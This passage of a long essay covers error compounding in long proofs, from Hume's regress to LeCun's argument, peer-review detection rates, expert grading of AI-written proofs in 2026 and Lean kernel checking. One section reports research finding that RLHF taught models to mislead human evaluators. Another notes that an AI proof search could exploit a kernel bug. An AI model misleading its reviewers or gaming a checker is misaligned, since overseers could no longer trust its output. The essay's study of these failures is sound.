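David Hume raised the same worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but the people who apply them make mistakes, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". He noted that merchants don't rely only on their accountants' skill, but also arrange the accounts in a way that gives extra security. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers, and if each of those were certain, the total would be certain too. Nobody thinks a long total is certain, so Hume concluded that even the smallest addition carries some doubt. In the formula, $(1-e)^n$ can fall below 1 for a large $n$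 only if $e$ is greater than zero.

Hume then went much further, arguing that an estimate of how reliable you are at sums is also a fallible judgement, which you ought to assess, and that this assessment needs assessing in turn. He thought each new doubt must remove a little confidence, until none was left. He didn't claim that anyone really stops believing things, because he thought human nature makes people hold beliefs regardless of such reasoning. He took the argument to show that belief doesn't rest on reason alone.

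The usual objection to Hume's argument goes back to his contemporary Thomas Reid. *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* (Millican, 2018) illustrates it with a person who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. Their records show that they get such equations right 95 per cent of the time, so they should be willing to pay up to $50 for insurance. They then worry that this figure is wrong, recheck the records, and find that it is really 97 per cent. The second judgement is fallible, as Hume said, but it has made them more confident of their answer.

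Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of something like a bet that pays only if several horses all win, where each extra race lowers the chance of success. In the same way, each step added to a proof lowers the chance that the whole proof is error-free. Repeated checks of the proof are more like witnesses to a single event, where another witness who agrees usually strengthens the case even if that witness isn't very reliable. Each favourable review therefore raises the chance that the proof is error-free. This fits Hume's description of mathematicians, whose confidence grows each time they go over a proof and grows more when their friends approve of it.

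Millican himself objects that reason doesn't oblige anyone to begin the regress. Assessing one's record at equations is useful because the record exists. Hardly anyone has a record of how well they assess their records, so there is usually no evidence on which to base a further round of doubt.

Even someone who accepts Hume's whole regress of doubts needn't lose all confidence. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out that multiplying the doubts together ignores the chance that a claim is true even though the judgement supporting it is mistaken. Suppose a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true if the judgement behind it is right and a 0.5 chance if it is wrong, and that the same holds for that judgement and every one behind it. Successive doubts lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.86 and then to 0.844, but each has a smaller effect than the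 last, and the probability never falls below $\tfrac56$, the solution of $p = 0.9p + 0.5(1-p)$.

The same correction applies to long proofs, because a theorem can be true even if its proof contains an error. If a proof has a 0.37 chance of being free of errors, and half the theorems with faulty proofs are true anyway, the chance that the theorem is true is $0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.5$, or about 0.68.

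### Whether errors compound in language models

A recent version of the argument applies to the writer of a text rather than its reader. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. LeCun gives the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as $(1-e)^n$, where $e$ is the chance of an error at each token and errors are assumed to be independent. He adds, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)."

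This is the earlier formula with $d = 0$, so it describes an author whose work nobody checks. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a text having no errors halves about every 70 tokens if 1 per cent of tokens are errors, and about every 700 if 0.1 per cent are. At those rates, a model could hardly write a correct page, let alone a long proof.

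Miranda accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions, especially that a model never recovers once it has gone wrong. He describes an alternative process that can leave the right track and return to it. If a model leaves the track with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.1, the chance of being on track eventually settles at $0.1/(0.1 + 0.01)$, or about 0.91. With the same 0.01 chance of error per step, LeCun's formula gives 0.00004 after 1,000 steps. Miranda proposes testing which description fits real systems better, but his post reports no results.

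For a proof, getting back on track has to mean replacing the faulty step, because correct steps that follow a false one don't repair it. An external checker makes this possible. Suppose a model rewrites each step until a checker accepts it, and the checker catches a fraction $d$ of errors. If each attempt is independent, the finished proof is free of errors with probability

$$\left(\frac{1-e}{1-ed}\right)^n,$$

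which is the formula for a clean review again. With a proof assistant as the checker, $d$ is close to 1 for faulty steps, and a very long formal proof becomes feasible even if the model makes mistakes constantly.

Without a checker, a model has to learn to correct itself. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a forum post, attributes the problem to the training data rather than to writing one token after another. As the post presents LeCun's argument, models would need an enormous collection of their own mistakes followed by corrections, which is unlikely ever to exist. Later experiments suggest that models can learn to correct themselves without such a collection.

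Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models could carry out a simple task without a mistake. They gave each model a list that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. They then supplied one word at a time, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the small and medium-sized ones completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would complete 69 turns without a mistake about half the time.

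Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The model did worse on the hundredth turn when the record had more mistakes, and larger models were just as susceptible. Errors made further errors more likely, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes.

The effect disappeared in models trained, by rewarding success, to reason in writing before answering. These did equally well on the hundredth turn even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues also tested how many additions leading models could do in a single reply while getting the right total at least 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Google's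 Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it never corrected any, its result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. They all wrote one token after another, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that only a major redesign could help. However, adding small numbers is much easier than proving lemmas, so we can infer little about the error rate for lemmas from an $e$ of 0.0001 for addition. People would also still need to check long proofs if the error rate were that low. At one error in 10,000 steps, an unchecked 10,000-step proof has only a 0.37 chance of being free of errors.

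### How many errors people find

Researchers have measured detection rates by planting errors in papers and sending them to reviewers. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into a paper, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that no reviewer found more than five. Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2008, using reports of three medical trials. As *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* explains, they removed the authors' names and added nine major errors to each report. More than 400 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read each one. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the average number of these errors they found ranged from about 2.6 to 3.0, so $d$ is roughly 0.3.

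If a reviewer who catches three errors in ten finds none in a 1,000-step argument, the chance that the argument is free of errors rises only from 0.37 to 0.50. It would take seven such reviewers, all with different blind spots, to match one who catches nine errors in ten.

The figure may understate how many errors reviewers of medical papers could find, because someone who finds two fatal flaws has enough reason to recommend rejection and may stop there. A reader with a detection rate of 0.3 would also have a 96 per cent chance of noticing at least one of nine errors, if the chances were independent, and one may be enough to stop a bad paper. But some reviewers in planted-error studies noticed none, according to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*. A long proof may also contain only one serious error, which a reader with the same detection rate would probably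 miss.

Mathematicians do better on short proofs. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory, which none of them researched. All eight mathematicians rejected a faulty nine-line proof of the true theorem that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The proof included the false claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. The number 21 is a counterexample, since its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave a remainder of 3.

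That result is impressive, but the sample is small. If the true detection rate for such an error were 0.7, all eight would still catch it about one time in 17. Students do much worse. Weber mentions an earlier study in which 13 undergraduates read a faulty proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of the 13 (15 per cent) did so for sound mathematical reasons. The other four reached the right verdict without finding a real fault.

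Weber also recorded how the mathematicians dealt with individual steps. They considered 225 assertions and accepted 199. They accepted 122 of these at once without comment and wrote or spoke a proper proof of only 15. For most of the others they gave an informal reason or tried some examples. One mathematician accepted a claim about every even power of 3 after trying only $3^2$. That claim was true, but the same habit could lead someone to accept the false claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime, which holds for every whole number from 0 to 39 and fails at 40.

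Four of the eight mathematicians also couldn't fully confirm a valid 20-line proof that a mathematics journal had published, though one of the four called it probably valid. They had at most 20 minutes for each argument, and Weber notes that mathematicians may normally spend weeks on a proof. More time would probably have settled many of these doubts.

How carefully the mathematicians checked a proof depended partly on who they thought had written it. Four said they were more likely to treat a dubious step as a mistake if a student had written it, and would try harder to make sense of it if a colleague had. One said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe a published proof if he didn't understand part of it. A single value of $d$ can't describe such a reader, because $d$ changes with the author's reputation.

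Mathematicians also sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) showed 109 research mathematicians one argument in undergraduate calculus, and they disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but agreed strongly about typical proofs that used standard methods, so the calculus result doesn't show that mathematicians' judgements are generally arbitrary. Still, two careful readers can report different numbers of errors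 in the same proof if one accepts a shortcut that the other calls a gap.

None of these experiments measured how well a specialist checks a long proof in their own field. A specialist has a better sense of which steps are suspicious, and might catch far more errors than the reviewers of the medical papers did. But nobody in Weber's study had to stay alert through 10,000 steps, or remember on page 150 a condition from page 12. The studies make it unreasonable to assume a detection rate of 0.9 without evidence, but they don't show what the rate is for a 166-page proof.

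### When an author learns what readers miss

The people who planted errors in these experiments weren't trying to fool anyone more than a fair test required, but training can give an AI system an incentive to produce errors that readers don't notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they will approve of. People approve of some wrong answers, so the reward favours those too.

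*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this in question answering and programming, using models that are now old. It concluded that an imperfect reward of this kind taught the models to exploit the weaknesses of human evaluators and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong. The researchers also tried rewarding a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, this reward did not encourage good explanations, and the model's unconvincing ones led evaluators to choose "unsure". Approval was therefore a poor measure of correctness, since evaluators could accept wrong answers and fail to accept correct ones. The tasks were much shorter than a research proof, and the size of the effect may be quite different for present systems and expert readers.

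Training for approval could matter for long proofs even if a model never learns to persuade. Suppose a model's proofs contain 20 errors on average, ten obvious and ten subtle. The reader catches all the obvious ones and eight of the subtle ones, so the detection rate $d$ is 0.9 and two errors get through. Training then removes all the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. The proofs look much better because the reader now finds eight errors instead of 18, but $d$ has dropped to 0.8 and two errors still get through.

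## What expert review of long AI-written proofs has found

Mathematicians ran into the limits of refereeing before any AI system wrote a long proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. The proof had some 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to twelve referees, who worked on it for years. In 2003 they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and were too exhausted to continue. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

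The figure of 99 per cent was the referees' judgement, not a measured rate. More reading was unlikely to raise it, because much of the remaining doubt concerned calculations that no person could repeat by hand, and the people best qualified to continue had stopped. Hales responded by organising Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in formal language so that proof assistants could check both the text and the calculations. He and his colleagues finished in 2014. During the project they published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated it.

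Readers of an AI-written proof often have nobody to ask about it, whereas the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof could at least question an author who understood his own argument.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems ten questions from their unpublished research. The eleven mathematicians knew the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week in February while anyone could try the problems. They had not planned to grade the solutions formally. Although their own proofs were at most five pages long, they soon found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics (*first proofs second batch of math problems test ai*).

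OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its staff at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 20 February, reports that the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis had persuaded them it was wrong. They still thought at least five other attempts had a high chance of being correct. They had asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented. OpenAI recognised its mistake about problem 2 within a week, but the organisers already had a correct solution to compare the attempt with, which nobody has for an open problem.

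For the next round, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the tests themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and gave four AI systems 24 hours to write solutions of at most twelve pages. One system failed on one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

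A solution passed if the editors, based on the referees' reports, rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Referees who couldn't decide whether an error was minor asked themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the repair. A passing proof could therefore contain errors. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two more received one that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. The best system solved six or seven of the ten, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

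The referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and skim over the hardest ones, so the amount of detail was a misleading guide to which steps were difficult. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that terrible mathematicians used to reveal themselves by emphasising the wrong things, and that AI had made this sign unreliable. The First Proof referees' experience suggests that AI proofs still emphasise the wrong things. But the organisers described this as a tendency of the AI solutions in general, and if the correct solutions share it, it can't help much in telling good proofs from bad ones.

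The referees also disagreed with one another more often than one might expect, given that the proofs were at most twelve pages long and in their own field, and that they often worked beside a colleague. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the graded solutions into a test for automatic checkers. It leaves out one system's ten solutions, which each contained many errors, and keeps only those of the remaining 29 on which the referees agreed. They agreed on 16, of which 13 were flawed and three correct. Some of the disagreement may concern the boundary between minor and major revisions, rather than whether an error existed.

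Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. The organisers changed the scoring for the third batch, whose results they released on 14 October. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could now lose marks, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. The penalty accounts for the time readers spend on a wrong proof.

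Max Weinreich, a mathematician who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, objects to the project's funding. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) points out that AI companies' donations paid for research grants to the referees judging those companies' products. The organisers acknowledge the grants and call them modest. The referees didn't know whose work they were grading, so it would be hard for them to favour a donor, and the organisers published every report, so others could easily notice a generous grade.

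### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

First Proof tested AI systems on questions that somebody had already answered. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* to have solved, or made substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. An internal model had found the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then produced Lean versions.

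*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on the ten results, as of 27 August, and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result. The wording is careful because the reports differ greatly in depth. One reviewer recalculated a central constant, about 0.6044, and got the same value, but didn't rederive all the estimates that lead to it. Three of the ten results had only one report each.

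The largest reservation concerns OpenAI's proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which sets an upper limit on the size of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it (in the plane, an area of 4.5). Two reviewers read the proof and neither confirmed an error. One asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several passages of analysis were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the proof as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a gap in a necessary step, and an omission that a reader can fill in without changing the claim. This label is more useful than an average of the two recommendations because it shows the next reader where to start.

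A different result attracted an objection that turned out to be false. It concerns players who play $n$ copies of a game at once, and how quickly their chance of winning them all falls. Let $W_i$ mean that they win copy $i$, let a bar mean "not", and let $W_D$ mean that they have won every copy in a set $D$. One step of the proof uses the condition

$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D} P(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D) > \delta,$$

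which says that the players' average chance of *losing* one of the other copies is greater than $\delta$. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning. If the players have a 0.95 chance of winning each remaining copy and $\delta$ is 0.1, the real condition fails, because 0.05 is less than 0.1, but the altered one holds. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which may even have had a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki had made the mistake in their own earlier audit, and they withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

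They deserve credit for that correction, but they are limited as judges. They organised the reviews, wrote some of them, and say they are not independent of the record they assess. They used generative AI to help organise, write and check the article. They didn't reconstruct the ten proofs, and they warn that 18 documents are not 18 independent reviewers. For most of the reports, outsiders also have little evidence of how good the reviewer was.

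Later work by other mathematicians is better evidence for some of the results, because extending a construction requires understanding much of it. One of OpenAI's proofs constructs a group that is not *sofic*. A group is a collection of operations, such as rotations, that can be combined and undone, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, Francesco Fournier-Facio soon used the same technical criterion to produce different examples, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined how the construction works and derived more.

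Thom was unusually well placed to do so. Scientific American reported that the key step combined ideas from two papers, one from 2016 and one from 2019, and Thom had co-authored the 2019 paper. He called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Review went quickly in this case, where a specialist already knew the ideas being combined and the new step was short.

Another result concerns the closest vector problem, which is the problem of finding the point of a grid nearest to a given target. OpenAI's theorem is that, under a standard assumption, no fast method can always come within a factor of $n^{1/400}$ of the best answer in $n$ dimensions. Zhao Song then claimed the same for a factor of almost $n^{1/8}$. When $n$ is a million, these factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. Any method that guaranteed an answer within 1.04 times the best distance would also guarantee one within 5.6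 times, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if their definitions and assumptions match. Song's preprint therefore supports OpenAI's conclusion but doesn't check its proof, and the support is only as strong as the preprint, which also needs reviewers.

A second proof can provide less support than it seems to. OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a claim about when an algebra built from a group determines the group, gives an infinite family of counterexamples. Shuoxing Zhou independently found a pair, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The refutation therefore no longer depends on OpenAI's proof alone, but the claim that its infinite family consists of counterexamples still does. Zhou also disclosed help from an OpenAI model, which makes the two arguments less independent than two human ones would be.

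### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts claiming results on 372 problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results that the company judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the results.

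Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* quotes a company representative acknowledging that about half of the results were released without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, as reported in Retraction Watch's news round-up *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. The company also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. According to Fakti, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae reported that outside experts had detected the error in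 the withdrawn papers.

The two dependent papers show a limit of reuse as evidence. They took the faulty construction as given, and writing them didn't reveal the fault. Kun and Thom worked through the mechanism of the proof they extended, which gave them a chance to notice if it failed. A theorem's citation count doesn't distinguish these two kinds of reuse.

By the second day, people had found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent, but that figure is a poor guide to how many contain one. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch he suspected more errors would turn up. Liu's survey records that an AI reviewer has since found mistakes in eleven of OpenAI's preprints. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.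 He was most worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote wrong proofs for the 3,600 or so problems that don't appear in the release, and that the company's checks passed one in a hundred of those proofs. Then about 36 of the published results would be false, or roughly one in ten. If the model had admitted failure on most of those problems, far fewer would be false. Readers can't tell these cases apart without knowing how often the model wrote a wrong proof and how often it admitted failure.

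Checking the release also required far more readers than were available. First Proof used 30 specialists for 39 short solutions. At that ratio, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 specialists, even if none were longer than twelve pages. Weinreich wrote before the release that journal editors already struggled to find a single referee for some excellent papers. He doubted that many people would volunteer to check AI-written papers by the thousand.

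Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard had looked at thirty manuscripts from the collection in number theory, his own field. He thought seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Mathematicians normally protect their time this way, but deleting the texts would also have discarded any correct proofs among them. Townsend suggested a gentler filter: announcing the manuscripts with Lean versions before the others.

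### Very long proofs

Plenty of experts wanted to read the fluid-flow proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September, but two weeks later they were still struggling with it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that its 166 pages were not written for humans, with no explanation of which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas might apply elsewhere. He thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

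Tristan Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. He is a rival with a grievance, since he believes OpenAI learned of the approach he and Levent Alpöge were taking, which the company denies. But he was also dissatisfied with the writing in his own preliminary paper, which he said OpenAI's announcement had forced him to rush out with heavy use of AI, though he thought its introduction at least contained all the key ideas. Knowing the key ideas lets a specialist try to rebuild the routine parts and concentrate on the rest, instead of having to treat every page as potentially crucial.

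The mathematicians' trust in the result rested on the Lean version. On 6 October, Anders Hansen's team reported that this version did not match the manuscript. Hansen still thought the Lean code represented a genuine solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean code does not verify the 166-page manuscript, and confidence in the manuscript has to come from the experts who found it so hard to follow.

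OpenAI announced its next claim about a famous problem on 26 October without releasing the proof to outside reviewers. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the framework physicists use to describe elementary particles has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long, so someone reading 40 pages a day would need 29 days to read it once. The company gave the manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it, according to the Hindustan Times.

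Holding the proof back could save other people years of work if it is wrong, and it lets a small group demand revisions before thousands of people start reading. But the committee has only five members, fewer than the panel that failed to finish checking the Kepler proof, and the mathematicians most likely to find a fault can't read the proof. Whether the theory exists also matters more to them than to physicists, many of whom already assume it does. OpenAI released its model's output for two other problems on the same day, so outside experts could start checking those at once.

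### Where the claims stood in November 2026

The table separates what a computer has checked from what experts have confirmed. It includes Alpöge's proof that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, which would answer a question that Heinz Hopf asked in 1947. (A complex structure lets mathematicians do calculus with complex numbers consistently all over a surface or higher-dimensional space.)

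| Claim | Machine check | Expert review | Latest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, 1 August | Lean versions of all ten | No surviving confirmed error, one proof incompletely verified | Sienicki and Sienicki, 10 September |
| Complex structure on the six-sphere, 23 August | Lean version | Considered plausible, scrutiny continuing | Liu, November |
| Fluid flow with an outside force, 8 September | Lean version that differs from the manuscript | Result widely believed, manuscript still hard to follow | Hindustan Times, after 29 October |
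| 722 manuscripts, 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of main results | Three withdrawn, others corrected, no overall verdict | Infobae, 29 November |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, 26 October | None released | None outside the committee | Hindustan Times, after 29 October |
| Riemann Hypothesis, 20 November | Several programs accepted the Lean proof | Formal statement vetted, argument not yet understood | Lean and Mathlib communities, 21 November, and Rubinstein's draft, 22 November |
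| Fluid flow without an outside force, 20 November | Lean library not independently checked | None, numerical part not released | Liu, November |

An earlier AI-written proof has fared better than any of these. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture that $n$ points in the plane can't have many more than $n$ pairs exactly one unit apart. Liu recounts that nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it, and that many in the field consider the result worthy of a leading journal. Although the argument was new to the mathematicians, other people could check their explanation without going back to the model's version.

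Review of the six-sphere proof is following the same course, but more slowly. Alpöge's manuscript is 108 pages long, and Philip Engel has written a self-contained exposition of it. Three months after the manuscript's release, experts had called the construction plausible but had not confirmed it.

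## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematicians trust the fluid-flow and Riemann proofs mainly because Lean accepted them, so it matters what Lean checks. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computation. Lean soon became a tool for mathematics as well.

### From a definition to an accepted theorem

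In Lean, the proof that the square of an odd number is odd takes a few lines:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : IsOdd n) : IsOdd (n * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

1. The author defines the terms. Here `IsOdd n` means that $n = 2k + 1$ for some natural number $k$.
2. The author states the theorem. For every natural number $n$, if $n$ is odd, then $n \times n$ is odd.
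3. The author supplies a proof, which starts after `by`. This one takes the $k$ that makes $n$ odd and offers $2k^2 + 2k$ as the number that makes $n^2$ odd. The command `ring` tells Lean to do the algebra.
4. Lean expands the proof into a fully detailed form, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference in it.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms that the proof depends on.

The command `ring` is a *tactic*, a helper program that finds steps the author would otherwise have to write out. *From Solvers to Research* explains that nobody needs to trust tactics, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. A bug in `ring` might stop it from finding a proof, but it can't make a working kernel accept a false identity. The same is true of an AI system that writes Lean code, however often it makes mistakes.

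The kernel can be small because Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". The kernel computes the object's type using a fixed set of rules and compares it with the type that the theorem declares. If any part of the object breaks a rule, it rejects the theorem.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third says that when objects are grouped by a chosen relation, related objects belong to the same group.

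If $\varphi$ is the formal statement and $A$ is the list of axioms, acceptance by a correct kernel establishes

$$A \vdash \varphi,$$

which means that $\varphi$ follows from $A$ by Lean's rules, with every term in $\varphi$ meaning exactly what its definition makes it mean. If the axioms are true, so is $\varphi$.

The kernel checks that each step of a proof is valid, but it can't show that the axioms are consistent. Suppose an author adds the axiom that the square of every natural number is odd. This contradicts $2 \times 2 = 4$, and anything follows from a contradiction, including $0 = 1$. The kernel would accept a proof of $0 = 1$ from that axiom because every step is valid. Acceptance is therefore worthless if the axioms are inconsistent. The newspaper claim that a successful check shows "no inconsistencies" is wrong for this reason, and it also makes the check sound weaker than it is.

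### Placeholders, added axioms and faulty kernels

An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning and adds a special axiom to the axiom list of every theorem that relies on the gap. The placeholder is useful because people can agree on a statement long before anyone can prove it. For example, a collection of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean and follows it with `sorry`.

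Lean's users have built a checking tool, Comparator, around this idea. According to its documentation on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, a trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the statement, usually with `sorry` in place of a proof. The proof's author submits a "solution" file, and the tool checks that it proves the same statement using only permitted axioms. A search for `sorry` in such a project will therefore find some deliberate placeholders. Sienicki and Sienicki warn readers of OpenAI's ten proofs not to mistake these for gaps, since OpenAI's records list none in the main results.

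Added axioms can also be legitimate. An author who wants to use a published theorem that nobody has put into Lean may declare it as an axiom for the time being. The result then depends on that theorem, and anyone can see this in the list.

A bug in the kernel would not show up in the list. If the kernel accepted one kind of false step, somebody could prove $0 = 1$ from the standard axioms alone. An AI system that tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever passes could exploit such a bug without anybody intending it to. Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs. Programmers guard against them by writing separate kernels in different languages. The Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, points out that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

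The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compares 36 of these checkers. In a round in progress in late 2026, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set. Nine of the other checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The valid proofs include one labelled "navier-stokes-euler", apparently OpenAI's, which 27 checkers accepted. Eight declined it or failed to finish. The remaining one, lean4lean, rejected it, but it also rejected six other valid proofs and accepted no invalid ones, so it is probably too strict. The 27 acceptances are not all independent, because several of the checkers are variants of the same program.

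### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the last two lines of the odd-number example and read only the definition, the statement and the list of axioms. The same would be true if the proof were ten million lines long, so people can check a proof that they could never have written.

Readers still have to check the definitions carefully. If the first line of the example had `n = k + 1` instead of `n = 2 * k + 1`, Lean would accept the theorem after a small change to the proof. The theorem would then mean that the square of a positive number is positive, but it could still be called `odd_square` because the kernel doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its meaning.

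In May 2025, on the Lean community's forum, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, Michael Rothgang quoted a line of the code with a Spanish comment describing the zeta function as a stub, or placeholder. Lean can check every step of a proof about a placeholder, but the result needn't be about the real zeta function.

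The same text can mean different things in Lean. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so $2 - 3$ is 0 and $2 - 3 + 3$ is 3. The statement `n - 3 + 3 = n` is therefore true for every $n$ if $n$ is declared as an integer, but not if $n$ is declared as a natural number. Eric Wieser noted in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025) that the same syntax can produce different things in different files. A tool that compares two statements therefore has to compare how Lean interprets them, not just their text.

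Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a more subtle example. They imagine a textbook that defines $N$ as the least natural number $n$ for which the equation

$$x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets $r = 1/(N+1)$ and remarks that obviously $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

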